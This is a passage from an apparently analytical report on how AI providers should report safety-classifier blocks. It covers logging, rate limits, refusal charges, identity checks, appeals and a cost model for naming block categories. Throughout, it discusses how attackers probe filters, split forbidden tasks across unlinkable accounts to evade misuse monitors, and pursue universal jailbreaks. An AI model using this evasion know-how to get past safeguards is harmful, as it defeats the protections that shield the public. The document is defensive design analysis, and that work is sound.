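| Azure, configurable filters | Customer | Category, severity and whether the filter acted | 4 | Undated |
| Azure, built-in layer | Provider | An error with empty filter results | 2 | Undated forum reply |
| Google, configurable filters | Customer | Category and two scores | 5 | Undated |
| Google, fixed filters | Provider | One code word | 3, or 1 for `OTHER` | Undated |
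| Amazon Bedrock guardrails | Customer | The customer's message and an optional trace | 3 or higher | Undated |

In the table, the only filters that return a severity or a score are those the customer configures or requests, not those the provider imposes. The contrast is clearest at Google and Microsoft, where the same customer can get detailed ratings from one filter and only a code or an empty field from another.

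Providers consistently withhold scores for the filters they impose, but they differ on whether to return the category. Anthropic returns it for its classifiers, and OpenAI does so with `cyber_policy`.

One explanation is that showing a score to a customer who controls the filter carries little risk. A customer who can set Google's harassment filter to `OFF` doesn't need to search for wording that gets past it, but does need the score to choose a sensible threshold. A filter that the provider imposes has to work against customers too, so a score would help the people it is meant to stop. This reasoning doesn't cover the customer's own end users, who can't change the settings and might want to get past the filter, but they see a score only if the app shows it to them.

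The filters' subject matter could explain the pattern just as well. Most configurable filters cover insults, sex and violence, while the imposed ones cover biological weapons, hacking and child abuse. Providers may withhold scores for the imposed filters because the stakes are higher, regardless of who controls the filter. The documentation doesn't show which explanation is right.

A provider's decision to name categories doesn't show that naming them is safe. Anthropic evidently found it acceptable, but someone would have to compare attackers' success before and after 28 May 2026 to learn whether it helped them. That would be difficult even for Anthropic with its own records, because it released a new model the same day, changed its charges for refusals five days later, and launched another model with a new category a week after that. Any of these could also explain a change in the attacks.

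A vague reply is also poor evidence that a detailed one would be dangerous. OpenAI returns `invalid_prompt` for policy blocks, while OpenRouter returns it for overlong prompts. For 85 minutes in July, a fault at OpenAI also produced it. The code may only be an old one that nobody has replaced, so a company that copied it because it thought OpenAI had chosen it for security could be mistaken.

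## Keeping the details in server logs

A service can send a vague reply and still keep a full record of why it blocked the request. MITRE recommends this for software errors in general. With a safety classifier, it works like this:

1. The classifier reads the text and returns a category and a score.
2. The server compares the score with the threshold, checks whether the account has an exception, and decides whether to block.
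3. The server saves the full reason under a request ID.
4. The caller receives a short message with the same ID.
5. If the caller reports a mistake, authorised staff use the ID to find the record.

An attacker learns little from the short message. An honest developer also learns little, until someone looks up the record.

### A sample record

Suppose the classifier blocks the chemistry teacher's question about household cleaners. The app receives this reply:

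> This request could not be completed. Request ID: req_4T9XK2

The server saves the record below. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value | What it is for | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Matching the block to an outage or a change in the classifier | Almost nobody |
| Request ID | req_4T9XK2 | Linking the reply to the record | Almost nobody, if the code is random |
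| Account | School app 5521, end user 308 | Contacting the developer and finding related blocks | Anyone who wants to know what a person asked about |
| Detector and version | Chemical weapons, input, 4.2 | Repeating the decision | An attacker choosing what to work around |
| Category | Chemical | Sending the report to the right specialist | Anyone who reads it as an accusation |
| Score | 0.62 | Seeing how close the decision was | An attacker testing new wording |
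| Threshold | 0.60 | Interpreting the score | The same attacker |
| Action | Blocked before the model ran | Telling a block from a warning | Almost nobody |
| Exception | Schools, threshold 0.70, expired 30 November | Explaining why similar accounts get different results | An attacker looking for accounts with looser limits |

The last row shows why this question was blocked. The question would have passed under the schools' threshold, so staff only need to renew the exception. Without that row, staff would see a score above the normal threshold and might tell the developer that the filter had worked correctly.

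The server should also record any exception that lets a flagged request through. Otherwise, that request looks the same in the logs as one the classifier never flagged. If the number of blocks falls, the team can't tell whether the classifier has improved or someone has made an exception too broad.

Much of this is ordinary logging practice. The UK's Department for Education asks developers to log a timestamp, the action, the reason for any failure and the request ID, and to identify the user without including sensitive information. For AI systems, OWASP adds the model version, the detection signals and any blocking action. It also suggests logging changes to the safeguards, which makes it easier to explain a sudden increase in blocks.

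### Finding the record again

Anthropic puts a request ID, which begins with `req_`, in a header of every reply and repeats it in the body of error messages. But Anthropic's system doesn't treat a classifier block as an error, and the body of its sample refusal contains a message ID, which begins with `msg_`, but no request ID. A developer who saves only the body may therefore lose the request ID that support staff need.

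OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends logging the ID from its `x-request-id` header. Developers can also attach their own unique code of up to 512 characters to a request. When no reply arrives, as in a timeout, OpenAI's support staff can use this code to check whether the company received the request. The teacher's app could show the same code on screen, so that a complaint quoting it could be matched to both the app's record and OpenAI's.

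Staff should check that the person asking about a request ID controls the account in the record before they disclose anything from it. Having the ID does not prove this, because people paste these codes into screenshots and public forums.

### Who can read the record

A developer who runs the filter can read everything it saves. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* describes a gateway that sends the caller a message written by the customer and records the filter's action in the request's trace, which the customer's engineers can read. If the gateway ran the check, its audit log also lists the call as "Denied" and includes the filter's name. If Amazon's Bedrock ran the check, the audit log doesn't show that the filter blocked the call, so engineers have to use the trace.

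The developer still has to choose what to save. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes another gateway, whose log records which policy matched and whether it matched the input or the output. The log includes the blocked text only if the customer turns on a separate setting. Kong also has an optional setting that returns the details to callers.

A developer blocked by a provider's filter can read only what the provider shows in its replies or console, and has to ask support for the rest. OpenAI invites reports when it repeatedly blocks "a clearly benign or authorized request". It asks for:

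- the request ID, if the developer has one
- when the block happened, including the time zone
- the wording of the safety message
- which model and which OpenAI product the developer was using
- the workspace or organisation involved
- a short description of the task, without sensitive details

An app can automatically save everything on this list except the description. This is worth doing before anything goes wrong, because support staff closed the report about "Hello" when nobody sent them an organisation ID. OpenAI tells people not to send passwords or proprietary data, so its staff may need their own copy of the request to judge whether the block was wrong. OpenAI doesn't promise to reveal the category or to reply within a certain time.

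### The same arrangement in card payments

Online shops already use a version of this arrangement. Stripe, which processes payments for businesses, lists 50 codes for declined cards. Many name something the customer can fix, such as an expired card or an incorrect security code. Stripe tells the merchant to show the customer only a generic decline for four codes: `fraudulent`, `lost_card`, `stolen_card` and `merchant_blacklist`, which means the payment matched the merchant's own block list.

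The merchant sees more detail than the customer. Stripe's *Declines* includes a sample record of a blocked payment, which contains the reason `highest_risk_level`, a risk level and the message "Stripe blocked this charge as too risky." Stripe's code documentation describes this message as written for the merchant, "not your customer". A sample in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* also contains a risk score of 92, but only merchants on certain plans receive the score.

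If a merchant's own rule blocks a customer they recognise, they can add the customer to an allow list. This stops the merchant's other rules from blocking future payments that match the entry, but it doesn't retry the blocked payment.

Stripe therefore tells customers when an ordinary mistake caused a decline, but hides suspicion of fraud. Even a message about a mistake can help a thief, since "incorrect security code" suggests that the rest of a stolen card's details may be right. Stripe evidently accepts that risk because honest customers mistype their codes too.

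The card fraud precedent supports a developer who keeps the details for its own engineers and shows end users a short message. It gives weaker support for a provider sharing details with developers, because the suspect in card fraud is usually the customer, whereas the person probing a classifier may be the developer.

Banks are a closer match for the provider. According to Stripe's *Card declines*, banks label most declines as generic and discuss the specifics only with the cardholder. The merchant can't find out why the card was declined and has to ask the customer to call the bank. The customer can at least talk to someone who can check their identity.

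Stripe also sends merchants an advice code, such as `try_again_later`, `confirm_card_data` or `do_not_try_again`. An LLM provider could similarly tell developers to change the request, use another model or appeal an account restriction. None of these messages would reveal a score or category, and any of them would have helped the developers who spent days testing "Hello".

### When the log fails

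Monitoring that groups errors by status code, as OpenAI's console does, works well for outages but misses Anthropic's classifier blocks, which return a success code. Suppose an app sends 10,000 requests a day and 50 fail with server errors. If a new classifier then blocks another 400, the error rate stays at 0.5% while the number of requests without an answer rises from 50 to 450. The team may learn of the blocks only when users complain.

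Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a replacement model, then setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. Anthropic marks a refused item in a batch as `succeeded`, so developers who send batches also need to check each result's contents. In Redpanda's system, chat app users receive the filter's message as if the model had written it, so the app may store the block as an ordinary answer.

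Without a version number in the log, staff who re-run a blocked prompt and see it pass can't tell whether someone has fixed the classifier, changed the threshold or sent a slightly different prompt. Kong's sample reply has a field for the filter's version, but its value is `DRAFT`, which doesn't identify which draft was running.

Logs also need a separate label for classifier outages. If Redpanda's gateway can't complete a check, it rejects the request with the message "guardrail evaluation failed". A team that counts these failures as blocks would mistake a network problem for a rise in false positives.

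### How long to keep the record

A request ID is useful only while the matching log exists. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days. A developer who waits two months to report a block may find that the log has been deleted. OpenAI retains nothing from its separate moderation service, so developers who want its scores later have to save them themselves.

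Some customers have zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store their prompts or answers. This protects confidential work, but it can leave support staff with nothing to read when a customer disputes a block.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep conversations by default, except for its most capable models, which require 30 days of retention. If its safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention. If a classifier's mistaken block counts as a flag, Anthropic could keep a harmless conversation that it would otherwise have deleted.

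Classifier scores can outlast the text they describe. An older, undated Anthropic policy, *Data input controls and audit*, sets a retention period of seven years for safety classification scores and up to two years for flagged text in some services. Once the text is gone, staff can see that a request scored high, but they can't check whether the score was right.

Providers are developing systems in which the customer keeps the detailed record. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed such a system in August. Automated systems look for misuse across related requests. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity. The customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

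Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which stores the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. The customer's staff review the flags. Bloomberg's Metz reported in November 2026 that Anthropic would also receive an alert but would have no access to the related data (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*).

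Both systems look for patterns of serious misuse, so they may not explain why a single request was wrongly blocked. They are for business customers, and Anthropic designed its version with banks, law firms and other large companies. But they weaken the argument that a provider must always withhold the details. A provider can give the details to customers it has reason to trust and still send everyone else a generic message.

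### Storing dangerous or private text

Reviewers need the blocked text to judge whether the classifier made a mistake, but it is also the riskiest thing to leave in a general log. It may contain a patient's medical history, a company's source code or instructions for a weapon. Engineers often copy logs into other tools, where many more people can search them, and the exposure may go unnoticed until someone finds a patient's name while looking for an unrelated bug.

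The UK Home Office tells its engineers to log full messages only for debugging, outside live systems, and only for the part of the application under investigation. That is good advice for most software but hard to follow with safety classifiers, because false positives happen in live systems and may be difficult to reproduce elsewhere.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the text in a separate store, delete it sooner than the rest of the record, and let very few people read it. Anthropic says that its staff cannot read retained conversations by default, and that a few approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled process, for example after its systems flag the content.

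If a service can't keep the text of a prompt, it can log a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. If the developer later supplies the prompt, staff can hash it and confirm that it is the one the classifier blocked. Hashing doesn't make the record anonymous, because someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash. OWASP recommends that records that may become evidence include a signed hash of the input, the output and details such as the model version, together with an independent timestamp. An investigator can then tell whether anyone has altered the record.

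### The cost of looking things up

Keeping the details in the server log doesn't help attackers, but it takes up the provider's staff time. In the earlier example, a service with a million requests a day wrongly blocked about 1,000. If developers reported one in twenty of those and each report took ten minutes to handle, staff would spend more than eight hours a day on reports. At 100 million requests a day, the provider would need about 104 people working eight-hour days.

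The signs that support is too slow are a growing queue, duplicate reports, and developers asking on forums what an error means. Providers can track the median time from a report to a useful answer, but none of the provider pages discussed here gives this figure.

Naming the category would let developers fix some of these blocks without filing a report. If it halved the reports, the larger provider would need 52 people instead of 104. The log is therefore a poor substitute for the category in routine cases. It is most useful when the category makes no sense, when someone wants the threshold or an exception changed, or when the problem is with the account.

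### Trying a rule without enforcing it

Operators can also use logs to find false positives before they affect anyone. In a detection-only trial, the service runs a new rule on real requests and records what the rule would have blocked, but lets the requests through. Kong and Redpanda recommend this for testing changes. In Kong's version, the caller receives the normal answer, so an attacker learns nothing about the new rule from the reply.

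Suppose a new rule flags 400 of a million requests. Reviewers read a random 100 of these and find that 80 were harmless. The best estimate is that 80% of the flags are wrong, give or take about 8 percentage points, so enforcing the rule would have wrongly blocked roughly 320 requests. The team can then change the threshold and run the trial again. The log should label the flagged requests "detected, not blocked" so that they aren't counted as real blocks.

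A trial is much worse at finding violations that the rule misses. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged requests and found no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million, which is ten times the number in the earlier example. To measure misses, the team should run the rule on test prompts known to break the policy.

Letting everything through is also too dangerous for some subjects. A provider testing a new biological-weapons classifier should keep blocking with the old one and only record the new one's results. It can then review the cases where the results differ, if it is allowed to keep the text long enough for someone to read it.

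## Making repeated probing costly

Category labels are more useful to an attacker who can collect thousands of them. Suppose naming the category saves an attacker one request in eight, as in the best case of the entropy example, so an attack takes 875 attempts instead of 1,000. The label then changes whether the attack succeeds only if the provider stops the attacker somewhere between 875 and 1,000 attempts. With a limit of 100 attempts, the attack fails with or without the label, and with no limit it succeeds either way, though the label makes it quicker.

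Attackers differ in skill, so whatever the limit on attempts, some will succeed within it only if refusals are detailed. Even so, detailed refusals are much less risky for a provider that can stop most attackers after a few dozen attempts than for one that lets them continue indefinitely. But everything that stops or slows an attacker also affects honest developers.

### Why a blocked request should cost more

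In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a formula for an attacker's burden that gives a blocked request more weight than an allowed one. They estimated the difference from the published rules of two social networks. Facebook stopped people from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them put 1,000 photos in one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that one account could probably send at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged requests as flagged ones.

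They also worked out how many accounts an attack would use up. Against a commercial detector of indecent images, one attack needed 225 requests, of which the detector flagged 172. A version redesigned to avoid flags needed 311 requests, but the detector flagged only 79. If each account lasts for seven flags, the first attack takes 25 accounts and the second takes 12, even though the second sends more requests.

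The rules of a social network in 2023 are a poor guide to what a language model provider does now, but the method still works. To find out how much a blocked request hinders an attacker, a provider has to know how many blocks it allows before it acts and how hard it is for the attacker to come back with a new account.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests a person or organisation can send in a given time. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 requests. At one request a minute, the attack takes about seven days, which may be long enough for someone to notice.

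An attacker with ten accounts could finish in about 17 hours, and one with 100 accounts in less than two. OWASP warns that using several accounts can make the real limit looser than the configured one, and suggests a cap on all users combined as well as a limit for each. However, an attacker could use up the shared cap and lock out honest users. OWASP also makes an exception for systems such as emergency dispatch, where a delay could be dangerous.

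Commercial limits are far looser than one request a minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the lowest standard limits for Claude Fable 5.1 as 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute. Under the token limit, a customer could send 10,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each in 40 minutes. Requests that share a long opening passage could take less time, because Anthropic doesn't count text it has already stored from an earlier request. New customers may start with lower limits that rise as they build up a history, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

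A provider can't lower these limits much without losing the businesses that need high ones. It could limit blocked requests instead. If each account were allowed 20 blocks a day, an attacker who needs 10,000 requests and has half of them blocked would take 250 days with one account. An honest developer with a false positive rate of 0.1% would reach the limit only by sending about 20,000 requests a day.

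But a few specialists get many of the wrong blocks. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. At that rate, an app for chemists would reach the daily limit of 20 blocks after about 77 requests. A developer who looks for one offending paragraph among 1,024 by repeated halving could use ten of those blocks in a single search. A limit on blocks therefore works better if the provider can raise it for customers who have explained what they do.

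Anthropic counts refused requests towards the ordinary rate limit. Probing therefore uses up an attacker's limit, but wrongly blocked requests also leave an honest developer with less capacity for other work. If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, the refused attempt counts against the first model's limit and the retry against the second's.

### Charging for refusals

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped billing for refusals that arrive before the model has written anything. On 24 September, it resumed billing for those in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories. Refusals at that stage are still free if they fall under `cyber` or `general_harms`, or if they name no category. If a classifier stops an answer midway, the customer pays for the prompt and the text already sent, whatever the category.

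Anthropic says it bills for these refusals to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale", and that it chose the three categories because it measures low volumes of false positives in them. A low volume means few honest customers pay for a mistake, but if a category has few blocks, most of them could still be wrong.

The charge itself is small. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so 10,000 refused requests of 2,000 tokens each cost

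10,000 × 2,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $200.

That is two cents per refusal. On Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November at $8 per million, the total is $160. Both totals are well below the $500 monthly spending limit on Anthropic's lowest standard tier.

A refusal is cheaper than an answer. With a 500-token reply, at Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, one of these requests would have cost the customer 4.5 cents in total. Debenedetti and colleagues thought a blocked request should cost the attacker about 1,000 times as much as an allowed one, but here it costs less than half as much. Billing for refusals ends free probing and may deter someone who is only curious. It won't stop anyone prepared to spend a few hundred dollars, and someone probing the `cyber` filter can avoid even that expense.

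Raising the charge would soon hurt honest customers. A provider would have to charge $10 per refusal to make 10,000 refusals cost $100,000. The imaginary service with a million requests a day wrongly blocks about 1,000 of them, so its honest customers would pay $10,000 a day for the classifier's mistakes.

Even the present charge can cost honest developers more than attackers, because it depends on the length of the prompt. An attacker can keep test prompts short. A developer whose agent has read 200,000 tokens of laboratory records pays $2 for one `bio` refusal, before any discount for stored text, and pays again if another model answers. The best argument for the charge is that it gives developers a reason to fix an app that keeps triggering refusals, but they need to know the category to fix it.

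### Knowing who is asking

Limits and charges work better if the provider knows which requests come from the same person, but in an app with many end users, the provider normally sees only the developer's account.

OpenAI recommends attaching a stable code, called a safety identifier, to each end user. It suggests creating the identifier by hashing a username or email address, so that the company never receives the address itself. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session code instead. The identifier doesn't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a developer whose app handles both text and live speech has to send the same one to each, or one person's history will be split.

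For biology and chemistry, OpenAI blocks a user's identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation, and all later GPT-5 requests with that identifier return an `identifier blocked` error. For cybersecurity, OpenAI suspends access temporarily. If the developer sends identifiers, the suspension may apply to one user, after warnings and human review. Otherwise, it may apply to the whole organisation.

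On 20 October 2026, Anthropic introduced a similar system called user profiles for platforms, gateways and companies that resell access to Claude. Anthropic's *User Profiles* explains that a platform registers each of its customers and identifies the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict one customer without affecting the others. The next day, Anthropic added fields that show the platform which customers are restricted or banned. Platforms can also request an automatic message when a restriction begins or ends, so they don't have to infer this from failed requests.

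A profile can also hold permissions. The sample record in Anthropic's *List User Profiles* includes an active "trust grant" for `cyber`, and the platform can send its customer a link to a verification portal. Anthropic can therefore tell a verified security company from a stranger with a new account, even when both send the same request through the same app.

Both systems depend on the developer's honesty. Anthropic says it does not verify the customer details that platforms supply. An attacker who is also the developer could invent a new end user for every request, so providers still need limits on the whole organisation. Identifiers are most useful against a bad end user of an honest app, and only if the app stops that person from signing up again, as OpenAI asks developers to do.

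### The price of a new account

An attacker who loses an account can open another, so a ban costs roughly the price of a new account. If an attack involves B blocked requests and the provider bans each account after b blocks, the attacker needs B/b accounts, rounded up. With 5,000 blocked requests and a ban after seven blocks per account, that is 715 accounts. Using invented prices, the total would be $715 at $1 per account and $35,750 at $50.

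A higher account price is a better deterrent than a charge for each refusal, because an honest user pays it only once while the attacker pays it hundreds of times. An honest chemist may also have to pay a per-refusal charge hundreds of times. A higher account price also makes a category label worth more to the attacker. If the label helps the attacker avoid one block in eight, the attack takes 625 accounts instead of 715, which saves $90 if accounts cost $1 and $4,500 if they cost $50. Even with the label, the attack is much more expensive with $50 accounts than with $1 accounts.

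OWASP recommends making repeated probing harder with measures such as puzzles that are hard for software to solve, a second login step, and identity verification. OpenAI similarly advises developers to require users to log in, and to ask for a credit card or an identity card if the risk is higher.

Some honest users object to identity checks. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for an identity document and access to their camera. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported a backlash on social media, where one user complained of "unexplainable decisions". According to the prompts, the check took about two minutes. Anthropic said it didn't train its models on the data and, unless the law required it, shared the data only with Persona, the company that ran the checks. Most people can spare two minutes, but the check may exclude someone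 who has no accepted document or has good reason not to link their name to their questions.

Users of verified-access programmes must meet more requirements but get more in return. OpenAI reviews applicants to Trusted Access for Cyber. Its basic approval, Daybreak Blue, covers only a particular person or service, organisation, model and product. More specialised models require separate approval, and customers of GPT-6 Cyber must list the internet addresses they will use. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, although the model has the same capabilities as the public Fable 5.2.

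These programmes make probing less necessary for honest specialists, who can ask for permission instead of hunting for wording that passes. They also make a ban more serious, since a verified company can't easily replace its identity. Small firms and independent researchers may find it harder to apply than large companies do. Someone with a stolen password could also misuse an account that has a good record.

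### Looking for related requests

A classifier that judges each request separately can't recognise a pattern across requests, so the provider can also compare requests over time for signs of probing, such as dozens of slightly different versions of one blocked prompt. OWASP recommends comparing each request with many earlier ones, not just the last, because an attacker may put unrelated questions in between. The UK AI Security Institute team also recommended this kind of monitoring.

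Counting blocks is simpler but can mislead, because requests from one app tend to fail together. Suppose an honest app sends 1,000 requests a day, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked. If the blocks were independent, the chance of ten or more in a day would be about one in 9 million, so a rule that suspends accounts after ten blocks in a day would seem very safe. But if a sentence in the app's instructions triggers the classifier, all 1,000 requests fail and the developer loses the account over one mistake. It would be fairer to count how many different versions of a blocked prompt the sender has tried, since a person who is probing changes the text, while software stuck in a loop resends it unchanged.

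Even this rule would catch some honest developers trying to fix a wrong block, and OWASP notes that legitimate testing and research can look like an attack. Vague error messages make this worse because honest developers have to experiment. If the message names the category, a developer may need two attempts instead of twenty, and the remaining long series of attempts are more likely to come from attackers.

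The published evidence on monitoring concerns a different kind of misuse, in which an attacker splits a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless and then combines the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but attackers who split their tasks could still often avoid it.

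Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* why this is so hard when an attacker uses several accounts that the provider can't connect. If three accounts each ask for one part of a forbidden task, they might belong to one attacker or to three strangers who each need one part for ordinary work. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on those records must treat them alike. A better classifier would not help, because the records don't show who receives the answers.

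If the attacker can't retry, the outcome provably depends on which accounts honest people use. If honest people who need the same parts use long-standing accounts, the provider can be stricter with new accounts and block few of them by mistake. If they also arrive through new accounts, any extra protection blocks more of them by mistake. Once the attacker can retry, the advantage of long-standing accounts disappears too. For any fixed low rate of mistaken blocks, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of retries grows.

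Sun and colleagues then tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. An attacker who learned only whether each request passed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan.

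That attacker had no category labels, so a generic message would have made no difference. Sun and colleagues' result shouldn't be applied directly to probing a classifier, because they studied requests that are acceptable one at a time. Probing produces many similar blocked requests, which a provider can spot more easily. In both cases, detection is weaker when the requests are spread across accounts. In the attack on the image detector, a provider would see 172 flags if it linked the 25 accounts, but only about seven per account if it judged them separately.

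Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. Monitoring is therefore a weak substitute for identity checks and works best alongside them.

### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

When a request is wrongly blocked, the developer loses one request, but a wrongful suspension can take a whole product offline. The more a provider relies on suspensions to deter probing, the more it needs a way to reverse mistaken ones.

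Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the figures for early 2026, and Anthropic's report for the previous half-year gives those for late 2025.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
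| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Either Anthropic was making more mistakes or it had become more willing to correct them, and the figures don't show which. The figures include bans for every reason, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, so they don't measure the accuracy of the safety classifiers.

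They also don't show how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of bans in the first half of 2026, but only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the others had been wrongly banned at the same rate as those who appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That estimate is probably far too high, because wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal.

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users have to log in to reach the appeal form and can still export data, though the violation may limit how much. OpenAI customers who lose access for cybersecurity reasons can ask support to restore it before the usual seven days are up. Even two days without access may be too long for a developer whose product depends on the model.

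OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual safety identifier, so a biology student whom it blocks by mistake stays blocked. The developer could give the student a new identifier, but OpenAI asks developers to prevent this. A permanent block is hard to defend when it is based on a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes, so a provider that can't reverse a block should use temporary restrictions instead.

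Acting in stages is safer. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises developers to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. A warning gives an honest developer time to fix the app, but it also prompts an attacker to switch accounts. If new accounts are easy to get, the attacker would have switched after a ban anyway, so the warning gives the attacker little extra help. It should name the policy area and, unlike the "Cyber Abuse" email, identify at least one of the requests that triggered it.

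### A lawful route for testers

Some people probe filters so they can report weaknesses. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults under agreed rules, lets them do this without risking their accounts.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. The first team to get those answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI accepted applications from 25 August to 15 September 2025, chose testers with relevant experience, and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The help pages in Anthropic's *Safeguards* also list a Model Safety Bug Bounty Program.

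The top prize is 125 times what Anthropic would charge for the 10,000 refusals in the earlier calculation. A skilled tester without harmful intentions would earn much more by reporting a weakness than by keeping it secret. The money won't tempt someone who wants to build a weapon, but a bounty makes such people easier to identify because honest testers no longer have to hide among them.

Bounties don't help a researcher whom the provider turns down or who won't sign a non-disclosure agreement. That researcher still has to choose between giving up and risking a ban. OpenAI also accepts reports of safety and security issues through a separate disclosure programme, but being able to report a finding is less useful than having permission to look for one. A bounty for jailbreaks also doesn't reward a developer who has found a false positive, though a provider could pay for those reports too.

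## Deciding what to show, by category and by recipient

A provider can vary how much it discloses about a block by category and by recipient. For example, it can name the category for insults but not for biological weapons, and it can tell a verified laboratory more than it tells someone with a new account. Asking five questions in order leads to a sensible choice in most cases.

### The decision procedure

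| Question | Answer | Rung it favours |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is one missed request? | It could cost lives | 2: a classifier stopped the request |
| | It would cause embarrassment or a small loss | 3: category |
| How often is the block wrong? | Often | 3 |
| | Rarely | 2 |
| Can the recipient act on the detail? | Yes | The lowest rung that points to the repair, usually 3 |
| | No | 1: generic message |
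| Could the recipient infer it anyway? | Yes | 3 |
| | No | 2 |
| Has the provider identified and limited the recipient? | Yes | 3, or 4 if a severity level would help |
| | No | 2 if a miss could cost lives, otherwise 3 |

The answers will often conflict. The provider should start at the rung suited to the harm a missed request could cause, and drop to rung 1 if the recipient can't use anything more than a generic message. It should raise a life-threatening category to rung 3 only if blocks in that category are often wrong and either an attacker could infer the category anyway or the provider has identified and limited the recipient. It should never use rung 0, because disguised blocks mostly deceive honest people.

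Potential harm comes first because it determines how strong the case for disclosure must be on the other questions. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks Claude not to give real help with weapons that could kill many people, even if the person asking probably has a legitimate purpose such as vaccine research. The harm also depends on the model behind the classifier, and Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and category according to what the model can do. Getting past a small model's filter achieves little if the model knows too little biology to give a dangerous answer.

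Error figures for each category should include both the share of blocks that are wrong, which shows how little reason a block gives to suspect the user, and the number of wrong blocks, which shows how much work a label could save in correcting them. If 18 of a category's 20 blocks in a year are wrong, the classifier is very inaccurate, but support staff could correct all 18 by hand.

The decision to show a detail can depend on whether an honest recipient could act on it and whether a hostile one could infer it anyway. An attacker who expects the label "biology" may not know that the service has a separate detector for laboratory methods, so the provider can name the category and withhold the detector.

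Identifying a customer helps only if the provider also limits what the customer can do. A verified company can still probe a filter if the provider doesn't count how many of its requests are blocked.

### Comparing the expected costs

The five questions are a shortcut for a comparison of expected costs. Adding a detail to the reply is worthwhile if

F × s > A × Δp × H.

On the left, F is the number of false blocks in a year, and s is the average repair cost the detail saves on each one. On the right, A is the number of probing attempts in a year, Δp is how much the detail raises each attempt's chance of success, and H is the average harm from a success. An attempt is everything one attacker sends before succeeding or giving up, which may be thousands of requests.

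The table applies the formula to two filters. One protects an online shop's customer-service chatbot from abuse and misuse. The other is a provider's biology classifier. All the inputs are invented.

| | Customer-service filter | Biology classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks a year (F) | 3,650 | 50,000 |
| Repair cost saved by naming the category (s) | $2 | $10 |
| **Expected saving** | **$7,300** | **$500,000** |
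| Probing attempts a year (A) | 500 | 20 |
| Added chance of success (Δp) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm from one success (H) | $200 | $100 million |
| **Expected harm** | **$1,000** | **$2 million** |
| Name the category? | Yes | No |

The repair cost looks low because one fix often prevents many later blocks. The $200 covers the staff time to deal with an embarrassing screenshot. The $100 million comes from assuming that one success in 1,000 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened and that does $100 billion of damage.

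For the shop, the saving is 7.3 times the expected harm. Both figures are products, so showing the category remains the better choice unless one of the numbers multiplied is worse than estimated by more than a factor of 7.3. The harm per success is the number most likely to be that far off. If the chatbot can issue refunds or look up other people's orders, one success could easily cost more than $1,460, and the shop should then withhold the category. Having staff approve the refunds would be even better.

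For the biology classifier, the expected harm of naming the category is four times the saving. Naming it becomes worthwhile if it adds less than 1 in 4,000 to an attacker's chance of success, which is plausible for someone who already knows they asked about biology. It also becomes worthwhile if a success is sufficiently less likely to lead to an attack, or if the label saves more than $40 per false block. An hour of a scientist's time may cost more than that.

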